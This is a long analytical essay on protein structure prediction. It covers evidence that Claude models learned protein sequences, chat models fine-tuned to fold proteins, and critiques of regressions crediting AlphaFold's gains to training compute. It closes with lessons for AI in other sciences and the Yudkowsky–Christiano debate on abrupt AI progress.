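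| Model | Accuracy on real minus shuffled proteins (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 45.1 |
| ProGen3-3B (protein language model) | 32.5 |
| ProtGPT3-10B (protein language model) | 27.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 27.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9 |
| GPT, Gemini and open-weight models | below 3 |

This is strong evidence that Anthropic trained its recent models on large numbers of protein sequences. The Claude models also did better on larger protein families, as protein language models do. Tu and a collaborator then tested the models on 56 proteins that first became public in August 2026, after the models' training data ended, and that shared less than 50% of their residues with any earlier relative. The latest Claude models could still predict them, so they had learned patterns that carry over to new proteins and weren't just reproducing stored sequences.

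Yet this knowledge hardly helped Fable 5.2 in the closed-book test of Dream-Folding-Bench. It beat every open protein language model that Tu ran, but its structure predictions scored only a few points above chance. Fable 5.2 lacks a trained folding network like ESMFold's, so it had to produce the coordinates by reasoning and writing code.

The useful information may also be harder to extract from a model of this kind. Thorstenson's methods for extracting contacts failed on two protein models trained to predict each residue only from those before it, and chat models normally learn the same way.

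A model can do some protein tasks without being trained on sequences. In a test Tu cites, the general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra ranked variants of SOD1, a much-studied human protein, as well as the protein language model ESM-2 did. GPT-6 Astra showed almost no knowledge of obscure sequences, so it may have learned about SOD1 from the scientific literature.

### Chat models trained to fold

Other researchers have tried training a chat model on structures directly. In *RumiFold*, Lu, Bau and Jin (2026) started with Qwen3-8B, an open chat model with 8 billion parameters. They left its weights unchanged and added small trainable matrices, called adapters, to every layer. The adapters have about 700 million parameters in total. For each residue, the model receives a description from ESMC, the protein language model behind ESMFold2, in place of a word.

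The chat model processes the protein twice, and the second pass receives the output of the first, much like recycling in AlphaFold 2. A single linear layer then converts the final output for each residue into nine numbers, three for its position and six for its orientation. RumiFold has no pair representation or triangle operations. It was trained on about 1.6 million structures, some from the PDB and the rest predicted by AlphaFold, with the same frame-aligned loss as AlphaFold 2.

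| Model | TM-score, FoldBench (334 chains) | TM-score, CASP16 (155 domains) |
|---|---|---|
| RumiFold | 0.840 | 0.714 |
| SimpleFold, 700 million parameters | 0.832 | 0.706 |

RumiFold was slightly worse than SimpleFold on local detail and also scored lower on two older test sets. Still, a chat model can learn to predict protein structures about as well as a small specialised network that also lacks a pair representation.

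ESMFold2 relies on the same ESMC model as RumiFold. It reached an lDDT of 0.85 on single chains from FoldBench without an alignment, compared with 0.78 for RumiFold. Training data, computing power and the exact scoring may differ, but the gap suggests that a specialised folding network still improves accuracy.

Training RumiFold took about three weeks on eight A100 GPUs, or at most about 4.5 × 10^21 operations. That is roughly two thirds of the upper limit for AlphaFold 2, but training ESMC alone had taken about 50 times as many operations as training RumiFold. To see whether the chat model's earlier training on text helped, Lu and colleagues repeated the procedure with shuffled weights and with random weights. The original weights worked better, which is some evidence that general training carries over to folding. However, the test favours the pretrained model, because the researchers kept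 the main weights fixed and a random network therefore couldn't learn useful ones.

In *Does Learning Protein Folding Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) used a much smaller training set of 1,000 proteins. Their version of Qwen3.5-9B scored 2.7 to 3.5 times as high on FoldBench as the original model, which had to write coordinates as text. Part of this gain probably comes from the new model's separate coordinate decoder.

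The main aim was to test whether learning about structures would improve reasoning in general. On ten benchmarks, most of them unrelated to proteins, average accuracy rose from 45.1% to 48.3%. Training on the same questions with mismatched answers lowered it by 0.3 points, so the correct structural information seems to matter.

The Chinese company SimpleX has gone further with Tetra-1, a language model released in preview in November 2026. It alternates between written reasoning and generating structures, so a user can ask in words for the shape a protein takes in a particular role. According to the Chinese news site ifeng's *语言模型推理折叠蛋白质？* (2026), Tetra-1 outperformed AlphaFold 3, IsoDDE and Claude Opus 5.5 on new structures without known relatives and on complexes. Like RumiFold, it was trained on structures by its developers, so its results don't show what a language model picks up from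 general training.

### Separating computing power from stored knowledge

Current frontier models take far more computing to train than GPT-3, which itself took far more than AlphaFold 2. Even so, access to databases raised Fable 5.2's score by nearly 33 points with no change in its training, which suggests that general training compute does not replace specialised methods and data. The gain was larger than the 28-point rise in the winning free modelling score between CASP13 and CASP14.

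Where the models succeed, computing power is only one possible explanation. They may also benefit from stored sequences, remembered structures or written knowledge of methods, which can be very valuable to a coding agent. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a test in which the model had to rebuild published biology AI tools from their papers. It recovered 82% of their original performance on average. If Dream-Folding-Bench had not banned neural networks, an agent with enough time and hardware might have trained a small copy of AlphaFold.

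The best control would be to train several copies of one model with the same architecture and the same total computing, but with different data:

1. the full training set;
2. the full set without protein sequences;
3. the full set without known structures or descriptions of them;
4. the full set without papers and code on structure prediction;
5. a set with none of these.

The researchers would replace whatever they removed with ordinary text. Each copy would then predict the same newly solved, unpublished structures without using databases. The drop in accuracy after each removal would measure how much that kind of knowledge contributed. The fifth copy is necessary because one source can make up for the absence of another, as BFD and MGnify did in AlphaFold 2. Repeating the experiment with models of several sizes would show how much computing power helps. If the fifth copy improved steadily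 with size, general training would explain much of the model's ability to predict structures.

This would be extremely expensive with a frontier model, but feasible with a much smaller one. A cheaper test could compare existing models' accuracy on structures published before and after their training data ended, matched for difficulty and template availability. Lower accuracy on the newer structures would suggest that the models were recalling the older ones. Researchers could also give every agent the same working programs for template modelling and fragment assembly. If the differences between agents then disappeared, they probably came from how well each agent could write such programs.

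## How much of the gain came from computing power

Computing power grew enormously in the years when protein structure prediction improved most and could plausibly explain much of the gain, but its contribution differed between systems. Extra computing did very little for Rosetta and probably a good deal for AlphaFold 2. Thompson, Ge and Manso found in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* that computing power accounted for 87% of the variation in accuracy among five systems. The systems also differed in method and data, and the 87% includes much of the effect of those differences.

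### A regression on five systems

Thompson and colleagues had usable figures for only five systems, including both AlphaFolds, and estimated each one's computing from its hardware and running time. They then fitted a straight line to accuracy against the logarithm of computing:

GDT_TS = 1.11 + 6.69 log10(C),

where C is in billions of operations. Each tenfold increase in computing therefore goes with 6.7 more points. The line gives a score of about 59 for the system with the least computing, 4.2 × 10^17 operations, and about 89 for the one with the most, 1.2 × 10^22.

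The R² of 0.87 is less impressive because the fit uses only five data points. Estimating the slope and intercept leaves three degrees of freedom. The slope has a standard error of 1.47, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 2.0 to 11.4 points per tenfold increase in computing power. Over the full range in the data, that amounts to an increase of 9 to 51 points.

The computing estimates are uncertain too. Thompson and colleagues had no figure for the first AlphaFold, so they assumed that it used four times as much computing as ProSPr, an independent imitation of its distance network. They warn that this may not capture the scale of AlphaFold's training. If the assumption is wrong by a factor of ten, AlphaFold's point moves by more than a fifth of the full range on a logarithmic scale. The largest estimate, presumably for AlphaFold 2, is about 1.7 times what that system's 128 TPU cores could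 have performed in 11 days at full speed. The paper also gives the range of computing as 100,000-fold in one place and 58,000-fold in another, although the endpoints it reports are only 29,000-fold apart.

The regression probably includes scores on easier targets, although the paper describes them all as free modelling scores. A garbled sentence in the paper seems to give a rise from 65 to 92 between 2015 and 2021. On free modelling targets, the best team's median was only about 40 in 2016, and AlphaFold 2's was 87.0. AlphaFold 2's median over all targets was 92.4, which is closer to the paper's final figure. If the regression does include easier targets, it leaves out much of the improvement on hard ones.

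### The case for causation

Two quantities that both rise over time will correlate even if neither affects the other. Thompson and colleagues checked for this using first differences, comparing the change in score from one system to the next with the change in the logarithm of computing power. The slope was 7.5 points per tenfold increase, close to the original estimate, with an R² of 0.95.

This check has only four data points, all derived from the same five systems, and two degrees of freedom. Its intercept estimates how much the score would change from one system to the next if computing power stayed the same. The estimate is −1.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −17 to +13, so the data are compatible with a large contribution from better methods at every step.

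New methods often arrive together with more computing, which is a bigger problem here than a shared trend over time. The year explains only 16% of the variation in computing among the five systems. Between the first and second AlphaFold, DeepMind changed the architecture, the loss function and the training data, and used perhaps 50 times as much computing. Taking differences cannot separate the effects of these changes, because they all occur in the same step.

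Thompson and colleagues base their causal claim more on experiments and spending than on these statistics. They argue that specialists in all five fields they studied (chess, Go, weather forecasting, oil exploration and proteins) have shown by experiment that more computing improves results. The US weather agency, for example, can let a one-hour forecast calculation run for two hours and see whether the forecast gets better. They also argue that organisations would hardly have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on these computers if the machines didn't help.

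Both arguments are reasonable for weather forecasting but weaker for proteins. The paper's own Rosetta@home experiment is the closest protein equivalent of the weather test. It supports a causal effect, but one 8 to 22 times smaller than the regression's slope. According to the paper, there was too little cost data on protein folding to analyse spending, and volunteers donated the computers for Rosetta@home. DeepMind paid for its hardware, but this shows only that it expected the hardware and its new methods together to be worth the money.

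The paper's conclusion is also more modest than its 87% figure. It attributes half or more of the improvement in the five fields to computing power "(and implicitly the algorithm changes needed to harness it)". AlphaFold 2's architecture is arguably one of those changes. If so, the 87% includes the effects of both computing power and much of the method, so it can't be used to compare the two.

### Thirty points or three

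The two slopes give very different answers for the same increase in computing. From 4.2 × 10^17 to 1.2 × 10^22 operations is a factor of about 29,000, or 4.46 factors of ten:

- At the regression's 6.69 points per factor of ten, the increase is worth about 30 points.
- At Rosetta's 0.3 to 0.8 points, it is worth 1.3 to 3.6.

The first figure overstates what computing power contributed by itself. Thirty points is roughly the whole difference between the worst and best systems in the regression, and because computing power is the only explanatory variable, its estimated effect includes the effects of everything that changed alongside it. The line would look the same if each new system had been 6.7 points better purely because of its design and its developers had happened to use ten times as much hardware.

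The second figure is too low for a newer system. Rosetta used its computing power to generate more candidate structures, without learning from them. AlphaFold 2 used most of its computing power for training, which improves every later prediction. We can't use a result about search in one program to estimate how much another program gains from training.

It does suggest that a shortage of raw operations did not hold the field back. If a home computer of 2009 performed a billion useful operations per second, the 588 million runs that Rosetta needed for one small piece of a ribosomal protein would have taken about 3 × 10^21 operations. That is roughly as many as AlphaFold 2's final training run, and about a year's work for Rosetta@home. Its volunteers' computers could not have trained AlphaFold 2, because processors training a single network must exchange a lot of data at every step, and home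 internet connections are far too slow for that. Still, protein researchers had access to about that many operations more than ten years before AlphaFold 2, but had no method that could make comparable use of them.

### Why the share depends on the order of change

Even perfect measurements would not give computing a unique share. Suppose someone could run an old and a new method with both a small and a large amount of computing. These scores are invented:

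| Invented GDT_TS scores | Small compute | Large compute |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 40 | 43 |
| New method | 60 | 85 |

The field gains 45 points by moving from the old method with little computing power to the new method with much more. If researchers get the bigger computers first, computing adds 3 points and the new method then adds 42. If they invent the method first, the method adds 20 points and computing then adds 25. Computing's share of the gain is therefore 7% or 56%, depending on the order.

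The difference is an interaction of 22 points, which appears only when both the method and the computing change, so it can't be credited to either alone. The Shapley value, a convention from game theory, averages each factor's contribution over the possible orders of making the changes. Here it would give computing 14 points and the method 31. This is a fair way to divide credit, but no experiment would show a 14-point gain from computing. With data as a third factor, there would be six possible orders to average over.

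Chess researchers can separate the effects of software and hardware by running old programs on new computers and new programs on old ones. Thompson and colleagues cite tests showing that a modern chess program on an ordinary 1994 personal computer would have played at Garry Kasparov's level, years before IBM's Deep Blue did so with far more computing power. Old chess programs also play much better on modern hardware.

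For the two AlphaFolds, there are rough figures for three of the four combinations of design and computing power. The first AlphaFold had a median lDDT of 0.62, after training with at most about 1.4 × 10^20 operations. OpenFold, which has AlphaFold 2's architecture, reached about 0.83 in short training runs with perhaps three times as much computing, and about 0.90 with full training. On these figures, three quarters of the gain came with the new design, before most of the extra computing.

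That proportion is only a rough guide, because the OpenFold scores come from somewhat easier proteins and because better data contributed to both steps. More importantly, the calculation changes the method first and then adds computing power. The missing result, for the first AlphaFold with 50 times as much training, would show how much computing power adds when it is increased before the method changes.

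### Training compute of the main systems

Most of the training totals in this comparison are estimates. Epoch AI's *Biology AI Models Documentation* describes two ways to make them. One is to count the operations the architecture performs on each training example. The other is to work from the hardware and training time, assuming that large runs typically achieve 30% to 50% of the chips' top speed. For DNABERT, a language model of DNA, the two methods gave 8.1 × 10^19 and 1.4 × 10^20 operations. Epoch AI expects even the estimates it labels "confident" to be off by up to a factor of three. An error of that size corresponds to about 3 points on the regression line.

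For AlphaFold 2, the hardware method gives 2 to 4 × 10^21 operations, and counting the operations gives a similar total. Wang and colleagues estimated that one pass through the network takes about 30 trillion operations. If training averaged 2.5 passes per example, and calculating the weight adjustments took as many operations as two more passes, each example took the equivalent of 4.5 passes. Ten million examples would then have taken about 1.4 × 10^21 operations, and fine-tuning on longer stretches of protein brings the total to about 2 × 10^21.

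The hardware-based estimate for the first AlphaFold is less certain because it depends on the precision of the arithmetic. A V100, a leading GPU of the time, can perform about ten times as many operations per second in a low-precision mode as it can with ordinary 32-bit numbers. Epoch AI notes that models from before 2019 typically used 32-bit numbers, so the table assumes the lower speed.

Most of the computation behind ESMFold went into training ESM-2. *ProtModernBERT* (2026) estimates that training the version of ESM-2 with 150 million parameters took about 10^21 operations. Training a version with 3 billion parameters on the same number of residues would have taken 20 times as many. For the largest version, with 15 billion parameters, Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* gives 10^22 operations or more.

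| System | Training compute (FLOP) | Main training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold (2018) | 4–7 × 10^19 | 29,427 structures | 58.9 GDT_TS, CASP13 free modelling |
| AlphaFold 2 (2020) | 2–4 × 10^21 | PDB and 355,993 predicted structures | 87.0 GDT_TS, CASP14 free modelling; 78.3 on 70 whole CASP14 proteins |
| ESMFold (2022) | about 2 × 10^22, mostly ESM-2 | 65 million sequences, then structures | 62.2 GDT_TS on the same 70 proteins |
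| SimpleFold, 700 million parameters (2025) | about 2 × 10^22, mostly ESM-2 | the same sequences, then experimental and predicted structures | 59.1 GDT_TS on the same 70 proteins |
| ESMFold2 (2026) | at least 2.4 × 10^23, mostly ESMC | 2.8 billion sequences, then structures | lDDT 0.85 on FoldBench, or 0.89 with an alignment |

The table omits Rosetta, which had almost no training, and the databases that both AlphaFolds search for each new protein.

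Training compute predicts accuracy poorly across these systems. ESMFold used 5 to 10 times as much as AlphaFold 2, so the regression predicts a score about 5 to 7 points higher. But ESMFold, which works without alignments, scored 16 points lower than AlphaFold 2 on the same 70 proteins. The regression's slope would probably have been much flatter if it had included several language models.

Similar models can also differ widely in efficiency. *ProtModernBERT* estimates that ProtBERT, an earlier protein language model, took about six times as much training compute as the 150-million-parameter ESM-2. It attributes the later models' lower compute use to better-chosen training data and better training procedures.

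The regression line can't continue much further. It reaches a GDT_TS of 100, which is practically unattainable, at about 6 × 10^23 operations. Epoch AI estimates that training xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein language model with 100 billion parameters, took about that many operations in 2023.

The timing doesn't help separate the effects of computing and method either. In *Announcing Expanded Biology AI Coverage*, Villalobos and Atanasov report that the computing used for biology models grew rapidly from 2017 to 2021 and notably slowed afterwards. Accuracy followed a similar course, but researchers also introduced distance prediction, attention and end-to-end training between 2017 and 2021. If computing grew by a factor of 2.2 a year, the slower rate Epoch AI found for leading specialised models, the regression line would imply a gain of about 4.6 points between the 2022 and 2024 rounds of CASP,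 but single-chain scores hardly changed.

### The computing spent on finding the method

None of these totals includes the computing used for experiments before the final training runs. DeepMind has described its final runs in detail but has not said how much computing it used for the experiments that led to them.

The runs DeepMind has described give a rough minimum for the total computing behind AlphaFold 2. They include five models for the contest, an earlier network that supplied the predicted structures, and about nine variants for the ablations. If the contest models were all separate full runs, and each variant trained for only the first week, these add up to about 12 times the computing of one final run. The designs that DeepMind tried and abandoned would add to that total.

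The hidden computing total may not have been enormous, because a team can spot a bad design in a short training run. OpenFold reached 90% of its final accuracy after 3% of its training. A team that stopped its weaker variants at that point could test about 33 of them with the computing power needed for one full run. But some differences between designs appear only late in training, so a team has to find out how far it can trust its short runs.

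Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 improvements in training methods used in two language models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much computing researchers used to develop each one. Among those that needed significant resources, the requirement doubled every year. Barnett nevertheless concludes that limits on computing alone would probably not slow such innovation dramatically. If protein research is similar, many of the ideas in AlphaFold 2 could have come from groups with modest hardware, although combining and tuning them may have taken more computing. This partly conflicts with AlQuraishi's view that the simple ideas in the first AlphaFold emerged because DeepMind could try many alternatives quickly.

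Training speed matters as well as the total amount of computation. *A Survey on Memory-Efficient Transformer-Based Model Training in AI for Science* (2025) reports that FastFold, a system that came before ScaleFold, cut AlphaFold 2's training time from 11 days to 2.81 days by dividing the work differently among processors. A team running one experiment after another could then do about 130 a year instead of 33.

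If the computing used for research experiments is included, part of the apparent gain from method becomes a gain from computing. AlphaFold 2's point on the regression would move to the right by a factor of ten or more. The older systems would also move, by unknown amounts, because Rosetta's developers ran experiments for many years too. The group that first finds a method does most of this research computing. Baker's group, for instance, could build RoseTTAFold without repeating DeepMind's experiments.

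### Compute-equivalent gain

Instead of dividing up the points, one can ask how much extra computing an improvement in method is worth. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) calls this the compute-equivalent gain and calculates it in three steps. It was written about improvements made to language models after training, but the steps apply to any method:

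1. Train a model without the improvement, using an amount of computing C, and measure its performance p.
2. Measure the performance p* of a model with the improvement and the same C.
3. Estimate the computing C′ that a model without the improvement would need to reach p*.

A new design's compute-equivalent gain is C′/C, where C is the number of operations it uses and C′ is the number the old design needs to match its performance. If the new design uses 10^20 operations and the old one needs 10^21, the gain is 10. This measure is more useful than benchmark points, because 5 points can be easy to gain on one test and very hard on another.

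The third step becomes unreliable when the old method improves slowly with more computing. Suppose a new method scores 28 points higher than an old one with equal computing. To match it, the old method would need about 15,000 times as much computing if it gains 6.7 points per tenfold increase, but about 2 billion times as much if it gains only 3. Both figures assume that the old method would keep improving at the same rate far beyond the amounts of computing anyone has tested it with.

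The gain can also change with scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) therefore treats it as a function f(C), where the new method with C/f(C) operations matches the old method with C operations. A single published multiplier is the value of this function at one C. If an improvement helps large models more than small ones, its multiplier will appear to grow over the years because researchers train larger models.

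In the invented table, the compute-equivalent gain also depends on where it is measured. If the large amount of compute is 100 times the small one, the old method gains 3 points from the increase, or 1.5 per factor of ten. At that rate, it would need about 13 factors of ten to make up the 20 points by which it trails at small compute, and 28 to make up the 42 points at large compute. The new method's compute-equivalent gain is therefore about 10^13 at small compute and 10^28 at large compute. Neither number means much, except that the old method could not have caught up through more computing.

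A ceiling on the score also distorts the gain, because the same number of points can be worth much more computing near the ceiling. For example, a method's best possible score might be 95, because of errors in the experimental structures, and each tenfold increase in computing might halve its distance from that ceiling. If it started at 55, it would then score 75, 85, 90 and 92.5. A 4-point improvement from 75 to 79 would reduce the distance from 20 to 16, which is worth about 2.1 times the computing. A 4-point improvement from 90 to 94 would reduce the distance from 5 to 1, which is worth about 210 times the computing.

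This scale also magnifies small errors. Near the top, a rise from 93 to 94 would count as a tenfold gain, but the choice of targets in a CASP round can easily shift a median score by more than one point. If a new method scored 96, above the old method's ceiling, no amount of computing power would let the old method match it, and the gain would be infinite.

The estimates are much more reliable when both versions reach the same accuracy, because no extrapolation is needed. Pairmixer took 34% less time to train than Boltz-1, a gain of about 1.5 times, and OpenFold's developers cut training time by 30% by changing the loss function, a gain of about 1.4 times. Both figures are based on training time rather than a count of operations. A comparable figure for AlphaFold 2 would require training the first AlphaFold's network with more and more computing power until it matched AlphaFold 2's accuracy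 or stopped improving.

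## What the record implies for AI in other sciences

People who argue that AI will speed up science in general often cite AlphaFold 2. Nielsen (2023), in *How is AI impacting science?*, called it the biggest success of AI in science so far and a "concrete prototype" for AI's effect on discovery. But protein researchers had several advantages that most scientists lack, and people who know the case well disagree about which mattered most.

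### What protein researchers had to start with

The Protein Data Bank opened in 1971 with seven structures, held about 170,000 when AlphaFold 2 competed in 2020, and holds about 240,000 now. The archive's American managers have estimated that redoing one structure would cost about $100,000 on average. At that price, replacing the 2020 archive would have cost about $17 billion, roughly 200,000 times couteiral's estimate for AlphaFold 2's final training run. Public funders paid for much of this work because biologists wanted the structures for their own research. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, AlQuraishi partly credits DeepMind's success to the Structural Genomics Initiative, a programme to determine structures in bulk.

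Money and data alone were not enough. AlQuraishi pointed out in *AlphaFold @ CASP13* that some drug companies had private collections of crystal structures that rivalled or exceeded the PDB for certain protein families. Yet they had spent almost nothing on methods for predicting structures.

Researchers also had about a thousand sequences for every known structure, and because of coevolution, those sequences contain information about structure. Many other sciences have plenty of unlabelled data, but the data help only if they contain information about what researchers want to predict.

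CASP gave the field an unusually strict test, which Lupas and colleagues describe as doubly blind, for both predictors and assessors. Its scoring did not depend on the method used, so it could measure the success of neural networks even though Moult and his fellow organisers had expected progress to come from physics.

Finally, the field had a well-defined quantity to predict. AlQuraishi lists five problems that people call protein folding: predicting the structure of one domain, the structure of a whole chain, the structure of a complex, a protein's alternative shapes, and the path a protein takes as it folds. AlphaFold 2 largely solved the first two, where each sequence usually has one right answer. AI tools still can't simulate how proteins change over time or model them inside cells, according to Quanta Magazine's *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn't End It*.

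DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has given similar criteria in talks. He looks for problems with an enormous number of possible solutions, a clear measure of success, and either plenty of data or an accurate simulator that can generate it.

### How neighbouring problems have fared

In 2020 AlQuraishi used criteria like these to guess what DeepMind would attempt next. He put protein complexes first because CASP already scored them, although there were only about a tenth as many structures to learn from as for single chains. He expected the step from single chains to complexes to be easier than the one AlphaFold 2 had just made. Drugs looked harder to him because small molecules are more varied than proteins and much of the data is private and unrepresentative. He thought protein function was too loosely defined and the folding process lacked data and a clear measure of success.

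Later results roughly follow this order. But complexes have proved harder than he hoped, and models still place drugs much less reliably when the molecule or the protein's binding pocket is unlike those in the training data. couteiral finds that progress has slowed since AlphaFold 2, although developers have put far more resources into later models.

These neighbouring problems are a useful test of what transfers, because researchers applied much the same methods to them with less suitable data. The problems may also be harder in themselves, so the shortage of suitable data may not fully explain the weaker results.

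AlQuraishi suggested that some problems in climate science might suit an effort like DeepMind's, without saying which. Short-range weather forecasting resembles structure prediction in that meteorologists have decades of observations and can check each forecast within days. Nobody can check a climate projection for 2080 until then, though. Researchers can test their models on past climates, but they already know what happened. Moult set up a blind contest for proteins because tests of structure prediction had the same weakness.

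### Specialised design, general methods or data

Jumper concluded from AlphaFold 2 that specialised design helps when data are scarce. Suitable built-in assumptions narrow the range of solutions a network could learn, so it can learn from fewer examples. The best evidence is that OpenFold roughly matched the first AlphaFold when trained on only 1,000 protein chains.

AlphaFold 2 benefited from knowledge that most experts wouldn't have chosen to build in. AlQuraishi writes that in 2018 he might have called its accuracy unachievable without physics-based methods such as molecular dynamics. DeepMind instead designed the model so that pairs of residues could exchange information through a third residue. A team in another science that wants to copy this approach therefore has to find out which of its experts' knowledge is worth building in.

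Richard Sutton drew the opposite lesson in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, mainly from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, researchers first built human experts' knowledge into their programs, which helped for a while. As computing became cheaper, programs that relied on the general methods of search and learning overtook those earlier programs. Sutton concluded that building in knowledge tends to hold researchers back in the long run.

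Some of the protein record fits Sutton's view. DeepMind dropped AlphaFold 2's rigid frames from AlphaFold 3, and other groups have since removed triangle attention without losing accuracy. ESMFold2 owes much of its accuracy to a fairly standard language model. But its folding network still keeps a pair representation, and no network without one has matched AlphaFold 2 on hard natural proteins. Search, one of Sutton's two general methods, helped Rosetta very little.

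A Go program can use more computing power to play more games against itself, and the resulting training data are reliable because the rules determine who won each game. By contrast, no quick calculation can determine whether a predicted protein structure is right. AlphaFold 2 did train on its own predictions, but it could not check whether they were correct. Sutton's lesson should therefore apply soonest in sciences with a fast, accurate simulator, and Jumper's in sciences where each new example requires an experiment.

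The two views are compatible if they describe different periods. Sutton was writing about decades of cheaper computing, while Jumper's team had to make the best use of the archive available at the time. General methods may also catch up in protein prediction partly by learning from structures that specialised networks predicted, as SimpleFold has begun to do.

Others give most of the credit to data and benchmarks. AlQuraishi partly agrees, since he thinks machine learning can only tackle problems with a lot of data that cover most of the possibilities. But data and benchmarks can both exist for years before a method makes use of them. The sequences needed to predict the structure of the bacterial protein CheY were available about a decade before a method that could use them, and CASP ran for about a decade with hardly any progress on hard targets.

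AlQuraishi thought CASP had slowed the field down. Groups kept their methods secret until each round's results came out, so they learned from one another only once every two years, whereas machine learning researchers typically shared results within months. He wanted to keep the contest but also have standard datasets, such as his own ProteinNet, and have groups publish their code, so that they could compare methods credibly between rounds.

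A successful model can also change the data that scientists collect next. *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) studied 530,495 proteins after AlphaFold 2's release. Where usable predictions covered the whole protein, experimenters deposited 41% more structures in total and 64% more for proteins already studied. AlphaFold 2 increased experimental work but shifted it towards familiar proteins. If this continues, the PDB could grow quickly without becoming much more varied. That would limit its value for training, since OpenFold gained more from varied examples than from extra ones.

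### Why a company overtook the universities

In 2018 DeepMind had about ten people working on protein structure prediction. AlQuraishi estimated that dozens of academic groups, with perhaps a few hundred researchers in total, were working on the same problem. He called DeepMind's win an indictment of academic science. After CASP14 he discussed the reasons again, in what he called "armchair sociology".

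He gave most weight to the particular people involved and doubted that a different team at DeepMind would have done as well. He ranked organisation second. DeepMind's researchers were experienced professionals with few administrative duties, while university laboratories depend on students and postdocs who soon leave. DeepMind's team could also share results constantly instead of guarding them from rivals. Its CASP14 abstract listed 18 joint first authors. That would be hard to imagine at a university, where careers depend on individual credit.

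DeepMind also differed from university laboratories in engineering. AlQuraishi thought that much of the first AlphaFold's success came from training networks on large computer systems, which is mainly a software problem. University laboratories employed almost no software engineers at competitive salaries. He also considered DeepMind's resources an advantage, but not the main one. The drug companies' poor showing supports his view, since they had plenty of money but didn't spend it on protein structure prediction.

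This is one insider's interpretation of one case, and it leaves out any well-organised industrial teams that failed at other scientific problems. Later events do fit it, however, since Baker's university group quickly followed with RoseTTAFold once it knew which ideas to combine.

AlQuraishi didn't want the rest of science to copy DeepMind. He thought its "fast and focused" approach was good for answering questions but not for asking them, and in most of biology finding the right question is the interesting part. Had the work taken several laboratories ten years, they would probably have published a wider range of ideas, some useful for other problems. DeepMind may have tried many approaches, but outsiders saw only the polished result. AlQuraishi still preferred having AlphaFold 2 to those other ideas, and he favoured a few concentrated projects alongside ordinary research.

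### Was AlphaFold 2 a break in the trend?

Innovation Growth Lab (2025), a research group that studies innovation policy, describes AlphaFold 2's performance as unanticipated. How surprising it was has become part of a wider argument about whether AI will become powerful abruptly or gradually. Two AI safety researchers, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, debated that question in writing in September 2021.

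Yudkowsky cited AlphaFold 2 as an example of abrupt progress. He granted that its ingredients may have had precedents elsewhere in AI, but argued that only DeepMind knew how to combine them. The result shocked specialists who had already been shocked by the first AlphaFold. He also argued that gradual technical progress can produce a sudden change in usefulness. AlphaFold 2 was the first version accurate enough to replace some laboratory work.

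Christiano expects rapid gains mainly in areas that have received little money or attention. He explained AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as a large laboratory taking over a problem where individual programmers had set the previous standard. He said much less about AlphaFold 2. He didn't know how many people worked on protein structure prediction, and he guessed that the system's value was small. The later rise in experimental deposits suggests that this guess was too low, at least for biology. For science as a whole, Innovation Growth Lab finds little robust evidence so far of AI's effects.

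Whether late investment in a small field explains AlphaFold 2 depends partly on how one measures the field. AlQuraishi contrasted proteins with Go, since only a handful of researchers had worked on Go, while hundreds had worked on proteins, some of them for decades. But the protein field had few engineers and almost no corporate money. One critic of Christiano made the more general objection that after almost any jump, someone can define the field narrowly enough to call it uncrowded.

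The timing also fits poorly with the investment explanation. AlQuraishi warned in 2018 that the benefit of DeepMind's engineering might not recur, since the company could be new to the field only once, but the next gain was even larger. DeepMind's arrival alone can't explain both gains, although the company may have kept increasing its effort between the two rounds.

The size of the break depends on the trend used for comparison. AlphaFold 2's free modelling median of 87 in 2020 was extraordinary compared with the flat scores of 2006 to 2014, but it was only 9 points above the score of about 78 that extending the 2016 to 2018 gain would have given. After CASP13, AlQuraishi made a similar extrapolation and predicted a score of about 85 in 2022, two years after the field actually reached that level. His prediction for the fine details was much less accurate. The runner-up in CASP14 roughly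 matched the trend he had predicted for the whole field.

Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus were surprised more by the timing of AlphaFold 2's breakthrough than by the breakthrough itself. From early 2019, they gave a more than 80% chance of a breakthrough in protein folding by 2031, under a definition so strict that AlphaFold 2 did not technically meet it.

Yudkowsky infers that an AI system could pass a critical threshold before any slightly weaker system has transformed the economy. Christiano replies that developing advanced AI won't resemble work in a small scientific field, because companies will already have invested heavily and found the easy improvements. He expects world output to double over four years before it first doubles in a single year, though he gave the faster alternative about a 30% chance.

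Yudkowsky and Christiano found it hard to identify near-term predictions on which they differed. One they found was whether an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky put the chance at 16% or more, and Christiano put it at 4%, later raising this to 8%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. This result favours Yudkowsky's view by a factor of at least two, which is modest evidence, and it comes from mathematics, not proteins.

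Their disagreement matters less for other sciences than for AI as a whole, because most scientific fields are small and Christiano also expects sudden gains where there has been little investment. Neither view helps much with predicting when those gains will come. AlQuraishi blamed his own missed forecast on the nature of unsolved scientific problems. He argued that experts can estimate the work left in an engineering project because they know the steps, but before AlphaFold 2 nobody knew whether the remaining steps would take a year or a century.
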